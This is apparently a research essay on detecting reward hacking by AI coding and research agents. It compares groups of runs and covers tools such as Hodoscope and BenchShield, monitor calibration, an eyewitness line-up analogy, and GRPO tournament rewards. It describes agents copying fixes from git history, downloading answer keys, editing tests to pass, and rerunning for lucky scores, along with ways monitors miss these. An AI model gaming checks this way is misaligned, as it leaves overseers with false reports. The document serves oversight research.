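The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checking groups of runs for identical or very similar code that received different grades. These checks supplemented an AI judge that examined individual solutions that had passed the tests. Different grades for the same code usually point to a flaw in the grader, which can lead it to reward cheating or punish honest work.

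*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which contradictions between runs would be easy to recognise. Agents had to predict labels that were independent coin flips, so no honest method could be right more than about half the time on new data. An agent could still score higher on the public test set by fitting its predictions to those labels. If seven runs report finding no pattern and an eighth reports 75% accuracy, the eighth needs an explanation, but an overseer who saw only that run might take it for good work.

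Prasad and colleagues also scored every submission on data the agents never saw. On tasks measured by accuracy, the scores of runs the judges labelled as reward hacking dropped by a median of 25 percentage points on the hidden data, compared with 0.5 points for the others. The judges could see the hidden scores, so the larger drop doesn't independently confirm their labels. But it does illustrate another useful comparison, between the same submission's results under two conditions.

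*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that agents that had found the answer key scored 47 out of 47 on a contract-analysis test. With the same instructions in a cleaned environment, the score was 68.1%. The cleaned environment also provided no tools, which may explain some of the drop.

Speed can also be a clue to misbehaviour. *Is it Thinking or Cheating?* observes that models exploit a loophole when that is easier than solving the task. Its method cuts a model's written reasoning short at different points and measures how early the partial reasoning is enough to earn a high reward. If run 7 reaches ten out of ten after two steps and the honest fixes took thirty, the overseer has a reason to look more closely. This isn't proof of cheating, because a talented or lucky agent can also be quick.

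Other forms of cheating consist entirely of repetition. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents submitted 1,601 methods for improving other models, and monitors confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of those cases, the agent had run the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. The problem would be obvious only from the series, because each submission could look normal on its own.

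### Finding misbehaviour nobody has described

A judge who knows which cheats to look for may not need to compare runs, but some cheats are new. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes agents that used "git log" to read a project's history and copy the official fix for a bug they were supposed to solve. When shown one such action, Claude Opus 4.6 called it "a routine investigation step", and it recognised the problem only after reading a report that explained the exploit.

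Their tool, Hodoscope, compares groups of runs to find actions that are unusually common in one group. The groups might be different models on the same benchmark, or one model on different versions of a task. The tool splits each trajectory into individual actions, and a language model summarises each action in two lines without naming particular files or projects. Software then places the summaries on a map, with similar actions close together. For each group g, it calculates

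difference at point p = density of group g at p − average density of the other groups at p

A high value means group g often does something the others rarely do. Hodoscope colours those regions red, and a person reads a few of the actions in them. The tool doesn't classify actions as misconduct, since an unusual action may just reflect a different way of working.

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the designers have removed. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of commands that searched the project's history. The designers had left the original code there, and the model was copying it. Without the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. Copying had also cut MiniMax-M2.5's time from 1,404 seconds to 376.

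Zhong and colleagues measured how much reading the tool saves by counting the actions a reviewer would examine before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. They tested the tool on Commit0, ImpossibleBench and a set of runs on the coding benchmark SWE-bench.

| Order in which the reviewer reads actions | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
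| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope cut the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. But the middle row shows that comparing groups accounted for most of that reduction only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two, starting with the suspect group's common actions was almost as quick. The counts are also for a reviewer who already knows which group to examine.

Hodoscope works best when misbehaviour is common in one group and rare in the others. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that cheating in a single run may not form a visible cluster, and that the signal weakens when every group cheats equally. Eight date-fixing runs would probably contain too few actions for a useful map. The method suits a developer who has thousands of runs and wants to know what misbehaviour to look for. A judge can then search individual runs for that misbehaviour.

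It also matters which runs are grouped together. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gave 17 models 38 tasks each and found hacking in 30.5% of runs on research-pipeline tasks, but in only 2.9% on more specialised tasks. The type of task explained much more of the variation than the model did. If most models exploit the same task, comparing their runs on that task will make the exploit look normal, while comparing runs across different tasks could reveal it.

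Describing a known cheat to a judge doesn't always help it detect cheating. Zhong and colleagues added six examples found with Hodoscope to the instructions of judges reading single runs from ImpossibleBench. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o mini but fell from 0.967 to 0.926 for GPT-5.4 mini. At a 5% false-alarm rate, GPT-5.4 mini caught 58% of the cheats with the examples and 86% without them. The examples may have made it look too narrowly for similar cases. The same could happen if an overseer compares new runs with one known cheat.

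### When the record lacks the evidence

Comparing runs can't reveal facts that none of their records contain. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the task, the agent's trajectory and the final score, and asked whether the agent had cheated. The model was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the cheats and wrongly accused 62.5% of the honest runs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a trajectory alone doesn't contain enough information. For example, it can omit which files the grader read and where the reward came from.

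Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because a judge with no useful evidence should be right about half the time on a balanced sample, and this one did worse. The reported error rates are consistent with a sample of 40 cheating and 40 honest runs. On a sample like that, a judge that guessed would do this badly only about one time in a hundred. Something in the records probably misled the model. For example, honest agents may look suspicious when they inspect a weak spot in the environment, and cheating may look like ordinary work.

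BenchShield's own system also records events on the computer that hosts the test, such as changes to protected files and the source of each reward. Zheng and colleagues report 96% accuracy for it, excluding runs on which the system declined to give a verdict. If those runs count as failures, it was right on 121 of 144, or 84%. The 36.4% comes from a different set of runs, so comparing it with either figure doesn't isolate the value of the extra records.

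A later experiment, *Truthgate* (2026), found almost the opposite. An AI judge caught all 11 cheats in a sample of coding runs, while rules applied to the host computer's record caught only one. In a pilot, the judge had wrongly flagged 2 of 57 honest runs. The samples in both experiments are small and probably contain different kinds of cheating. A host record is good evidence that an agent wrote to a forbidden file, but it provides little evidence about whether permitted code solves the problem.

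Whether comparing runs could help depends on what the judge is missing. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, agents must work out which billing records belong to the same customer. One agent built a matching program from the data, while another found the hidden answers in a public repository and copied them into the required format. Both received full marks. The second agent downloaded the answers itself, so a judge who missed the download when reading that run alone might notice it beside a run that didn't need it.

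Without the grader's records, eight trajectories are no better than one for determining whether an edited file ever reached the grader, although the scores may offer a hint. An attempted exploit may not have affected the grading, since Zheng and colleagues found that many agents had tried exploits that the grader ignored. The overseer would do better to keep the grader's log, or to grade the submission again with a clean copy of the tests.

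Where the evidence appears in a run also matters. Among the 314 cheating trajectories that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success came at 76%. A judge who shortened eight long runs to their beginnings and final messages would often cut out the cheating.

### What a clean test would look like

A clean test of whether comparing runs helps needs many runs of each task, some honest and some not, with labels that don't depend on the judge being tested. Such runs now exist. *hacktrace* (2026) draws on a pool of 89,900 coding runs over 690 problems, about 130 per problem, although an AI judge supplied many of the labels. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids the need for an AI judge by planting loopholes whose use software can detect with certainty. Prasad and colleagues found that the same agent sometimes took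 a shortcut and sometimes didn't on tasks with the same structure, so groups of honest and dishonest runs can arise without anyone inventing the cheats.

The same judge would then assess each run under several conditions, with the same definition of cheating and no hint about how many cheats to expect.

| What the judge sees | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| One run | The baseline |
| One run, plus a written description of normal work on the task | Whether background knowledge is enough |
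| One run among seven runs of other tasks | Whether any additional runs help, as in TRACE |
| One run among seven runs of the same task | Whether comparing attempts at one task helps |

The judge should rate how suspicious each run is and identify the step that justifies the rating. Researchers could then compare areas under the ROC curve within each task. Pooling tasks would be misleading, because a judge could score well by recognising which tasks agents are more likely to cheat on. Researchers should also report missed cheats and false alarms at a fixed threshold, and include groups that are all clean or all cheating. Runs judged alone need as many judgments as runs judged in groups.

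## What happens when no run in the group is bad, or all of them are?

If all eight agents in the date-fixing example had repaired the function honestly, an overseer ranking the runs by suspicion would still have to rank one as the most suspicious, perhaps because its agent had read a test file. If all eight had rewritten the failing tests, the overseer would still have to rank one as the least suspicious, and that run would look innocent beside the others.

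A group with no bad runs and a group with only bad runs could end up with identical Bradley–Terry scores, because the formula uses only the differences between runs. No score on the scale separates acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct. More comparisons within a group would measure the differences more precisely, but they can't establish such a threshold.

### How often does a group contain both kinds of run?

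Comparison can only bring out the contrast between honest work and cheating if the group contains both. If each of eight runs cheats with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a mixed group is

P(mixed) = 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every run is honest and the chance that every run cheats.

| Chance that a run cheats | All honest | Mixed | All cheating |
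|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 34% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99% | 0.4% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 57% | 43% |
| 99% | under 0.1% | 8% | 92% |

Contrast is therefore scarce when cheating is rare or when nearly every run cheats. When 5% of runs cheat, an overseer who must name one run will accuse an honest agent in 66% of groups, however good the ranking. When 90% cheat, naming one run is almost always correct but leaves about six other cheats unnamed. Exactly one run is honest in 38% of those groups, so a judge looking for the odd one out may pick the honest one. This could be one reason TRACE's judges named hacks more accurately when most of a cluster was benign.

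Real runs of one model on one task are correlated because they share the model's habits and the task's loopholes. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its runs overall because a tenth of its tasks contain an exploit that it uses half the time. Nearly every group on those tasks is mixed and no other group is, so about 10% of all groups are mixed instead of 34%. For a given average p, differences between tasks can only lower the share of mixed groups. The curve of P(mixed) against p bends downwards everywhere, so its average over several values of p is below its height at the average p.

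Cheating runs also cluster in the same groups. If runs are independent and each has a 5% chance of cheating, a group with any cheating usually has one cheating run, but in the correlated example it has about four. During training, a model that discovers an exploit may go from almost never using it on a task to almost always using it. Comparison is then informative for only a limited time, and once every run cheats equally, GRPO has no better run in the group to reinforce.

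### Witnesses who choose the closest match

Police line-ups have the same problem. A witness typically looks at one suspect and at least five "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. If the police suspect the wrong person, everyone in the line-up is innocent.

Wells (1984), in *Psychology of Lineup Identifications*, argued that witnesses tend to choose whoever in the lineup looks most like the culprit, which he called relative judgment. A witness making an absolute judgment would instead compare each face with the remembered one and accept it only if the match was good enough. Wells, Small and colleagues point out in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (1998) that relative judgment gives a witness no way to conclude that the culprit is absent.

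In one experiment, 200 witnesses to a staged crime were shown a line-up. Some saw six people, including the culprit. Others saw the same line-up with the culprit's photograph removed and not replaced. The experimenters told everyone that the culprit might not be in the line-up.

| | Chose the culprit | Chose the most popular innocent person | Chose another innocent person | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
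| Culprit present | 54% | 13% | 12% | 21% |
| Culprit removed | – | 38% | 30% | 32% |

If the 54% had chosen the culprit purely because they recognised him, about 75% of the second group should have chosen nobody, but only 32% did. Most of the others moved to the next-best face. Witnesses may still have had a threshold, since some did reject the line-up, and a witness with a very lenient threshold would also switch faces.

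Warning witnesses that the culprit may not be in a line-up, and giving them a "none of the above" option, can reduce false identifications. In a 1981 experiment by Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine, some witnesses were led to expect the culprit and had no such option. When he was absent, 78% of them picked someone anyway, compared with 33% of witnesses who had both the warning and the option. When he was present, 87% of the warned witnesses still identified him. The experiment changed the warning and the form together, so it can't separate their effects.

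In 1985 Rod Lindsay and Wells tried to prevent relative judgment by showing witnesses one face at a time. The witness had to say yes or no to each face before seeing the next, and the first yes ended the procedure. *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* (McAdoo and Gronlund, 2016) reports that in the 1985 experiment, witnesses who saw the faces together picked the innocent suspect 43% of the time when the culprit was absent, compared with 17% for those who saw them in sequence. Correct identifications fell only from 58% to 50%. Canada, the United Kingdom and about 30% of US jurisdictions later adopted some form of the sequential method.

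### Does seeing the faces together help?

Later researchers asked whether sequential line-ups had made witnesses better at telling guilty from innocent suspects or just less willing to choose anyone. Supporters had often judged the method by the ratio of the correct identification rate to the false identification rate. *A Signal-Detection-Based Diagnostic-Feature Model of Eyewitness Identification* (Wixted and Mickes, 2014) shows that this ratio rises whenever witnesses become more cautious, even if their memory is no better. In the paper's example, a lenient witness identifies 66% of guilty suspects and 34% of innocent ones, a ratio of 1.9. A strict witness with the same memory identifies 25% of guilty suspects and 2% of innocent ones, a ratio of 12.5.

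ROC curves avoid this problem because they show performance at every level of caution. The first three studies to use them found that witnesses were better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones when they saw the faces together. Wixted and Mickes suggest that seeing the faces together shows witnesses which features are useless. If a witness remembers a young white man with an oval face, and everyone in the line-up is young and white, the witness can ignore age and race and concentrate on the shape of the face. An overseer who sees eight repairs of one function could likewise ignore the steps they share and look at where they differ.

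The best field evidence comes from 348 witnesses to robberies in Houston. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, report an estimated d′ of 2.9 for simultaneous line-ups and 2.0 for sequential ones. Nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty, so the estimates depend on a statistical model. The model also implied that 65% of the line-ups contained an innocent suspect, which would mean the culprit was usually absent. In a laboratory study with 6,230 participants, where the researchers knew who was guilty, d′ was 1.96 for simultaneous line-ups and 1.69 for sequential ones.

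*Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) argues instead that ROC curves can mislead when the two procedures have different rules. A lenient witness in a sequential line-up may say yes to an innocent person before the culprit appears, which lowers the curve even if the witness would have recognised the culprit. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* shows this effect in a simulation that gives witnesses in both formats the same memory. Kaesler and colleagues therefore built a separate model of each procedure. In their experiment with 589 participants, discriminability (d′) was 1.83 for simultaneous line-ups and 1.89 for sequential ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Two sets of earlier studies also showed little or no difference, although witnesses were more cautious with sequential line-ups.

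That objection doesn't apply to the Houston and laboratory results, because those witnesses saw every face even after saying yes. But a recent direct test didn't support the proposed explanation. In *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026) edited photographs so that everyone in a line-up had the culprit's eyes, nose or mouth, and tracked where 100 participants looked. Overall, participants didn't look less at the shared feature, and those who did look at it less were no more accurate. Accuracy also didn't differ significantly between the two formats. The culprit was in every line-up and participants had to choose someone, so the experiment can't show how often people make false accusations when the culprit is absent. People may also discount a feature without looking at it less.

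The American Psychology-Law Society's 2020 recommendations contain no preference for sequential line-ups. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) attributes this change to a large field study that found minimal differences between the formats when police followed other good practices. Many US police departments still use the sequential method. The evidence now favors the simultaneous format for telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, but its advantage may be small, and witnesses in both formats need a threshold for choosing someone. Psychologists on both sides of the dispute still want witnesses to be told that the culprit may be absent.

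Overseers of agents can read a complete record, while eyewitnesses rely on their memory of a face, so we can't use the size of any advantage from line-ups to estimate the advantage of comparing agent runs. Overseers still need a threshold, because that need comes from the structure of the task.

### The right order on the wrong scale

An overseer can also rank runs correctly while giving all of them scores that are too low. On a calibrated scale, a score has a fixed meaning, so a developer can send every run scored 7 or above to a person for review. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, measures ranking and calibration separately in *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). It had 16 models rate 2,904 coding sessions for severity from 1 to 10, reading one session at a time. A language model had inserted failures, such as exposed passwords or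 unauthorised deletions, into real sessions.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the best at ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference ratings. GPT-5.5 was the best calibrated, with an average error of 0.90 points. Two of the sessions show how these measures can diverge.

| Judge | Agent ran a production system when asked only to fix a bug | Agent saved a website token that was public by design |
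|---|---|---|
| Reference rating | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the sessions correctly, but with an alert threshold of 7, neither would have reported the first. GPT-5.5 would have reported both. Lowering the threshold to 5 would fix the problem for Opus 4.8 on these two sessions, but a developer could learn that only from cases with known ratings.

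The reference ratings came from a longer process in which several AI models were told what failure had been inserted. Apollo Research's staff agreed with 99 of the 100 ratings they checked by hand. Even so, the results partly measure how closely one set of models' ratings matches another's.

Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) suggests that ranking sessions and scoring them depend on different parts of a judge's instructions. Deleting the rubric, which explained what each score meant, raised the average error by 0.084 points from a baseline of 0.975 but changed the rank correlation by only 0.003. Deleting a worked example had a smaller effect of the same kind. The rubric had also helped to produce the reference ratings, so deleting it was bound to reduce agreement somewhat. Still, these judges could tell which sessions were worse without the rubric, although they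 needed it to decide how bad a session was.

### Letting the judge answer "none" or "all"

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge that any number of runs may involve cheating, from none to all eight, and to ask for a verdict on each. The judge is then no longer forced to accuse a run, but still has to decide how much evidence is enough. The gap in suspicion between the most suspicious run and the next is a poor guide. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* describes a model in which witnesses weigh this kind of gap as well as the strength of the best match. A clear gap is informative in a line-up with one culprit, but two agent runs with the same cheat would show no gap between them, and one of eight clean runs might stand out merely because it is unusual.

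A judge may find it harder to say that all the runs are bad than that none are. If every agent edits the same test file, the edit can look like a normal part of the task. A written rule that the original tests must stay intact would help more than giving the judge an extra answer option.

Developers can test whether a judge uses these answers properly by adapting another of Wells's ideas, from a 1984 experiment in which 192 students witnessed what they believed was a real theft. Half of them first saw a blank line-up, in which everyone was known to be innocent. Those who picked nobody from it were less likely to make a false identification in the real line-up that followed. A developer could give an AI judge some groups of runs known to be all clean and others known to be all cheating. If the judge still flags one or two runs in every group, it is responding to the format of the comparison.

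### Reference runs

A reference run can give scores from different groups a common zero point. Suppose a developer puts the same run, whose conduct is known, into every group for a task and sets its suspicion score to 0. If a judge finds another run more suspicious than the reference in 90% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that run a score of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A group of eight cheating runs then no longer looks like a group of eight honest ones.

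The choice of reference run determines what the zero means. An honest but untidy run may look suspicious next to an exemplary one such as run 1, and a subtle cheat may look clean next to a flagrant one. A borderline run is a more useful reference, provided that the developer has decided whether the agent's behavior is allowed. For example, the agent may have changed a test it believed to be wrong and said so. Deciding whether to allow this is still an absolute judgment, but the developer can make it once, carefully, and reuse it in thousands of comparisons.

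The reference should come from the same task, because differences between tasks would otherwise affect the score. It also covers only the kind of misconduct it shows, so a judge given run 4 as its example of cheating could miss the stored answers in run 7.

A known clean run also works like a filler, because a judge who flags it has made a visible mistake. Quigley-McBride and Blackall report that about a third of real witnesses identify a filler, even under good procedures. But a witness guessing at random in a six-person line-up picks a filler five times in six, whereas a judge guessing among eight unknown runs and one clean reference picks the reference only once in nine. One clean run therefore exposes few false accusations. Adding more clean runs would expose more, but it would also give the judge more to read. *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions*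 found that larger line-ups made people worse at detecting the culprit's presence and more likely to guess.

### Runs from other models

When nearly every run by one model cheats, a developer can get a mixed group, with some runs that cheat and some that don't, by adding runs from another model or from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the same model from before it learned the exploit. If four runs come from a model that cheats 99% of the time and four from one that cheats 5% of the time, the group is almost certain to be mixed. If the second model cheats 90% of the time, the chance of a mixed group is only 37%. The developer therefore needs a model that rarely uses the same exploit, which may be hard to find if cheating depends more on the task than on the model, as it did in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*.

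The method does little when cheating is rare. If both models cheat in 5% of runs, the chance of a mixed group is still 34%. The judge may also flag runs for being unfamiliar or unusually good rather than for cheating, because an earlier checkpoint is usually less capable and another model may write in a different style.

### A separate check on each run

The most direct remedy is to judge every run against a fixed standard as well as comparing it with the others. Some checks, such as rerunning the original tests, need no judge, but others need one with a calibrated threshold. Asking the same model repeatedly does little for calibration, because its bias remains. Apollo Research got better results by averaging across models from different companies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 together had an average error of 0.85, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to 0.82. These combinations were selected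 because they did best on the same data, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

False alarms also accumulate across a group. If a threshold wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, it will flag at least one run in 34% of groups of eight honest runs. To reduce that to 5% of groups, the developer would need a threshold that flags only 0.6% of honest runs. For a judge with a d′ of 2, this stricter threshold would reduce the share of cheats caught from 64% to 31%. It makes sense if a single flag discards the whole group, but not if each flag only sends one run to a reviewer.

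A ranking could reduce the number of separate checks. The overseer would check the most suspicious run first, continue down the list and stop at the first clean one. With a perfect ranking and 5% of runs cheating, this takes an average of 1.4 checks per group instead of eight. When 90% of runs cheat, it takes 7.8, so the ranking barely helps. Stopping early is also risky when the ranking is imperfect. With a d′ of 1, the overseer would miss a lone cheat among eight runs 61% of the time. An overseer who can't check every run can use the ranking to decide which runs to check first, but should also check some of the lower-ranked runs at random.

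## How does comparison fit training methods that sample runs in groups?

Overseers' judgments can affect what an agent learns as well as which runs people investigate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader gives each attempt a number called a reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares runs with one another during training, even when the grader scores them separately.

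### From rewards to advantages

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) traces GRPO to a 2024 paper on DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics. That paper introduced GRPO as a way to cut training costs. Older methods train a second model to predict how much reward the agent should expect on a task, then measure each run against the prediction. The second model is often about as large as the agent (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *CoRPO*). GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of several runs of the same task, typically 4 to 16.

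For each run i in the group, the training software converts the reward r into an advantage A:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Training makes everything the model wrote in a run somewhat more likely if the run's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero, although GRPO limits how far one update can move the model.

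Suppose the reward in the date-fixing example is the number of tests passed. The mean is 8.5 and the standard deviation is 2, so run 1, with ten passes, has an advantage of (10 − 8.5)/2 = 0.75. Runs 2, 4 and 7 get the same advantage, although runs 4 and 7 cheated. Run 3, which fixed the common case and reported the remaining failures, gets −0.25. Training would therefore encourage cheating as much as a full repair, and discourage an honest partial fix.

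### Scores and win rates can have the same effect

Suppose an AI judge scores four travel plans at 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.85. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Another judge compares every pair and produces the same ranking, so the plans win 0, 1/3, 2/3 and all of their comparisons. Using those win rates as rewards gives the same advantages.

GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in spread between the scores and the win rates. When scores are evenly spaced, as they are here, comparison can improve training only by ordering the runs more accurately.

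A ranking also discards the size of the gaps between scores. If the best plan had scored 0.95, its advantage would have been 1.72, but the advantage computed from its win rate would still have been 1.34. This is a loss only if the size of the gaps in the judge's scores reflects real differences in quality.

The result also depends on dividing by σ, a step that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out. Without it, the four original scores give advantages of at most 0.015, while the win rates give advantages of up to 0.5. A developer could get the same increase by multiplying the scores by 33, so this isn't a reason to compare runs either.

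Rankings and scores differ most when the runs are equally good. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *DRIFT* (2026) explains. A ranking without ties never gives equal rewards, so eight equally good runs would receive advantages from −1.53 to 1.53, even if the judge had ordered them at random.

### When noise decides the advantages

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that separate scores become less useful as an agent improves. The team, at Alibaba, trains agents for open-ended jobs such as planning trips, which have no answer key, so an AI judge has to supply the rewards. As the agent's runs become more alike, the judge scores nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge scored each run of one example task repeatedly, a single run's scores varied about as much as scores varied between runs.

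Dividing by σ then magnifies the noise. If four equally good plans score 0.83, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.85, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, which are as large as the advantages for real differences. Bunching does harm when the remaining differences are mostly noise, but not by itself, as the earlier example showed.

One task is weak evidence for how often this happens, but the training results fit the complaint. Zhang and colleagues first taught the model Qwen3-8B, by imitation, to use travel tools. Its plans then beat those of a stronger commercial model in 16.4% of comparisons, excluding ties. After GRPO training with each run scored separately, the figure was still 16.4%.

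### A seeded knockout

ArenaRL replaces the scores with a tournament. In each match, the judge sees two runs, including their reasoning, tool calls and final answers, and rates both against a written rubric. The judge then rates them again in the opposite order, and the software adds each run's two ratings. The run with the higher total wins.

The result of a simple knockout depends on the draw, because the two best runs may meet in the first round. Zhang and colleagues therefore seed the runs, as tennis tournaments do. The model produces one run, the anchor, by choosing its most likely next word at every step. The judge compares every other run with the anchor to put them in a rough order. In the knockout, the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on. Runs that survive more rounds rank higher, and average ratings separate runs that went out in the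 same round. The software spreads the ranks evenly from 0 to 1 and passes them to GRPO as rewards.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents with five tournament formats, using groups of eight runs.

| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each run with the anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss tournament | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
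| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair, with half the comparisons. The test had only 250 tasks, so chance could move each figure by about three percentage points. The order of the formats is therefore uncertain, but the improvement over 16.4% is much too large to be due to chance.

With groups of 16, the seeded knockout reached 41.8%. On a second set of tasks, researching a question online and writing a report, it won 64.3% of comparisons, while GRPO with separate scores won 25.2%. Those win rates cover only runs that produced a valid report, which 99% of ArenaRL's runs did but only 17% of GRPO's.

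These results measure the quality of plans and reports, not whether the agent acted honestly, and AI judges gave the verdicts. One of the two judges in the final evaluation, Qwen3-Max, had also supplied the rewards during training, so the agent may have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. Zhang and colleagues report that AI and human verdicts agreed 73.9% of the time.

### Comparison, more evidence or more judgments?

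The judge in ArenaRL had three advantages over the judge that scored runs separately. It saw two runs at once, saw how the agent had worked as well as the final answer, and judged each run several times.

A later experiment helps separate the first two. In *ArenaFlow*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with Pref-GRPO, which compares every pair, and showed the judge only final answers. The agent's win rate was 32.2%, so comparison can produce a large gain even when the judge can't see the agent's work.

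The number of judgments could still explain part of the difference between the methods. With groups of 16, Pref-GRPO judged each run 15 times, while ordinary GRPO scored it once. Another method in the experiment, Writing-Zero, compared answers with randomly chosen references, and its win rate fell between the other two, at 25.8%. We would expect this if repeated judgments contributed to the difference, but Writing-Zero also gives the model only a crude better-or-worse signal, which could affect its win rate too.

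Benton and Gallacher found that much of comparison's apparent advantage in marking essays came from extra judgments, and the same could be true here. If the real differences between runs are as large as the noise in one score, and both are normally distributed, single scores put a random pair of runs in the right order 75% of the time. Averaging seven independent scores per run raises that to 88%, using about as many judge calls as Pref-GRPO. Neither *ArenaRL* nor *ArenaFlow* reports testing comparison against scores averaged this way.

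GRPO gives every step of a run the same advantage, so in the date-fixing example it encourages run 4's edits to the tests as much as its useful work. In *ArenaFlow*, the judge also names the steps that decided each match, and training encourages those steps more if the run did well overall. Removing this feature lowered the agent's win rate from 55.4% to 48.6%. Three human annotators largely agreed with the judge about which steps mattered. But if the judge mistook run 4 for a good repair, it might name the edited tests as the decisive step, and training would encourage the cheating more strongly than anything else in the run.

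### Repeated tournaments

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use repetition instead of seeding to reduce the effect of chance pairings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to research questions online and write long answers. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and a larger model judged them against a rubric specific to that question.

In one version of the tournament, the judge picks the better answer in each pair until one remains. In the other, it picks the best two of each group of four until two remain. An answer gets a point for every round it wins. The software shuffles the answers, repeats the tournament up to eight times, and rescales the total points so that the best answer gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then adds 1 if the answer follows the required format, and GRPO uses the sum as the reward.

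The best version scored 55.09 on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks, after two passes through the training data. The best competing method, GDPO, scored 50.71. But the results went up and down as the number of repeats changed.

| Repeats | Pairs, after one pass | Pairs, after two | Fours, after one pass | Fours, after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
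| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

With groups of four, three repeats did much worse than two, whereas scores should rise steadily and level off if extra repeats simply reduced noise. Yang and colleagues suggest that different formats suit different stages of training, but each figure comes from a single training run, so luck is at least as good an explanation. After two passes, the ten tournament settings averaged 51.8, only about a point above GDPO, and four of them scored below it.

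GDPO uses separate scores, with one judgment for each rubric item, and it did as well as comparing every pair of answers, which scored 50.57. Ordinary GRPO scored 41.20 with the same kind of scores and 32.14 with one overall score per answer, which was no better than the untrained model. How a training method uses separate scores can therefore matter as much as whether the judge compares answers.

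The main evaluation used the same judge as the training, so Yang and colleagues checked for overfitting by having a different model score some of the agents after one pass. Agents trained with tournaments in groups of four still did better, scoring 38.6 to 43.1, against 35.5 for agents trained by comparing every pair. Both judges ranked agents trained with two or four repeats above those trained with one or three. On a separate test of medical questions, tournament-trained agents scored 51.1 to 52.5, slightly above the 50.6 for the best method that scored runs separately.

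### The cost of comparing

Scoring eight runs individually takes eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The gap widens with larger groups. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardAnything* that ten runs make 45 pairs, and that each comparison may require long written reasoning.

The judge reads more than the number of calls suggests, because each comparison includes at least two runs. The table below estimates how many tokens the judge reads for eight runs of 115,000 tokens each, the average length in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

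| Method | Judge calls | Times the judge reads a run | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each run once | 8 | 8 | 0.9 million |
| Score each run seven times | 56 | 56 | 6.4 million |
| Compare every pair once | 28 | 56 | 6.4 million |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 56 | 112 | 12.9 million |
| Seeded knockout, both orders | 28 | 56 | 6.4 million |
| Knockout in pairs, three repeats | 21 | 42 | 4.8 million |
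| Tournament in fours, eight repeats | 24 | 96 | 11.0 million |
| Rank all eight in one prompt | 1 | 8 | 0.9 million |

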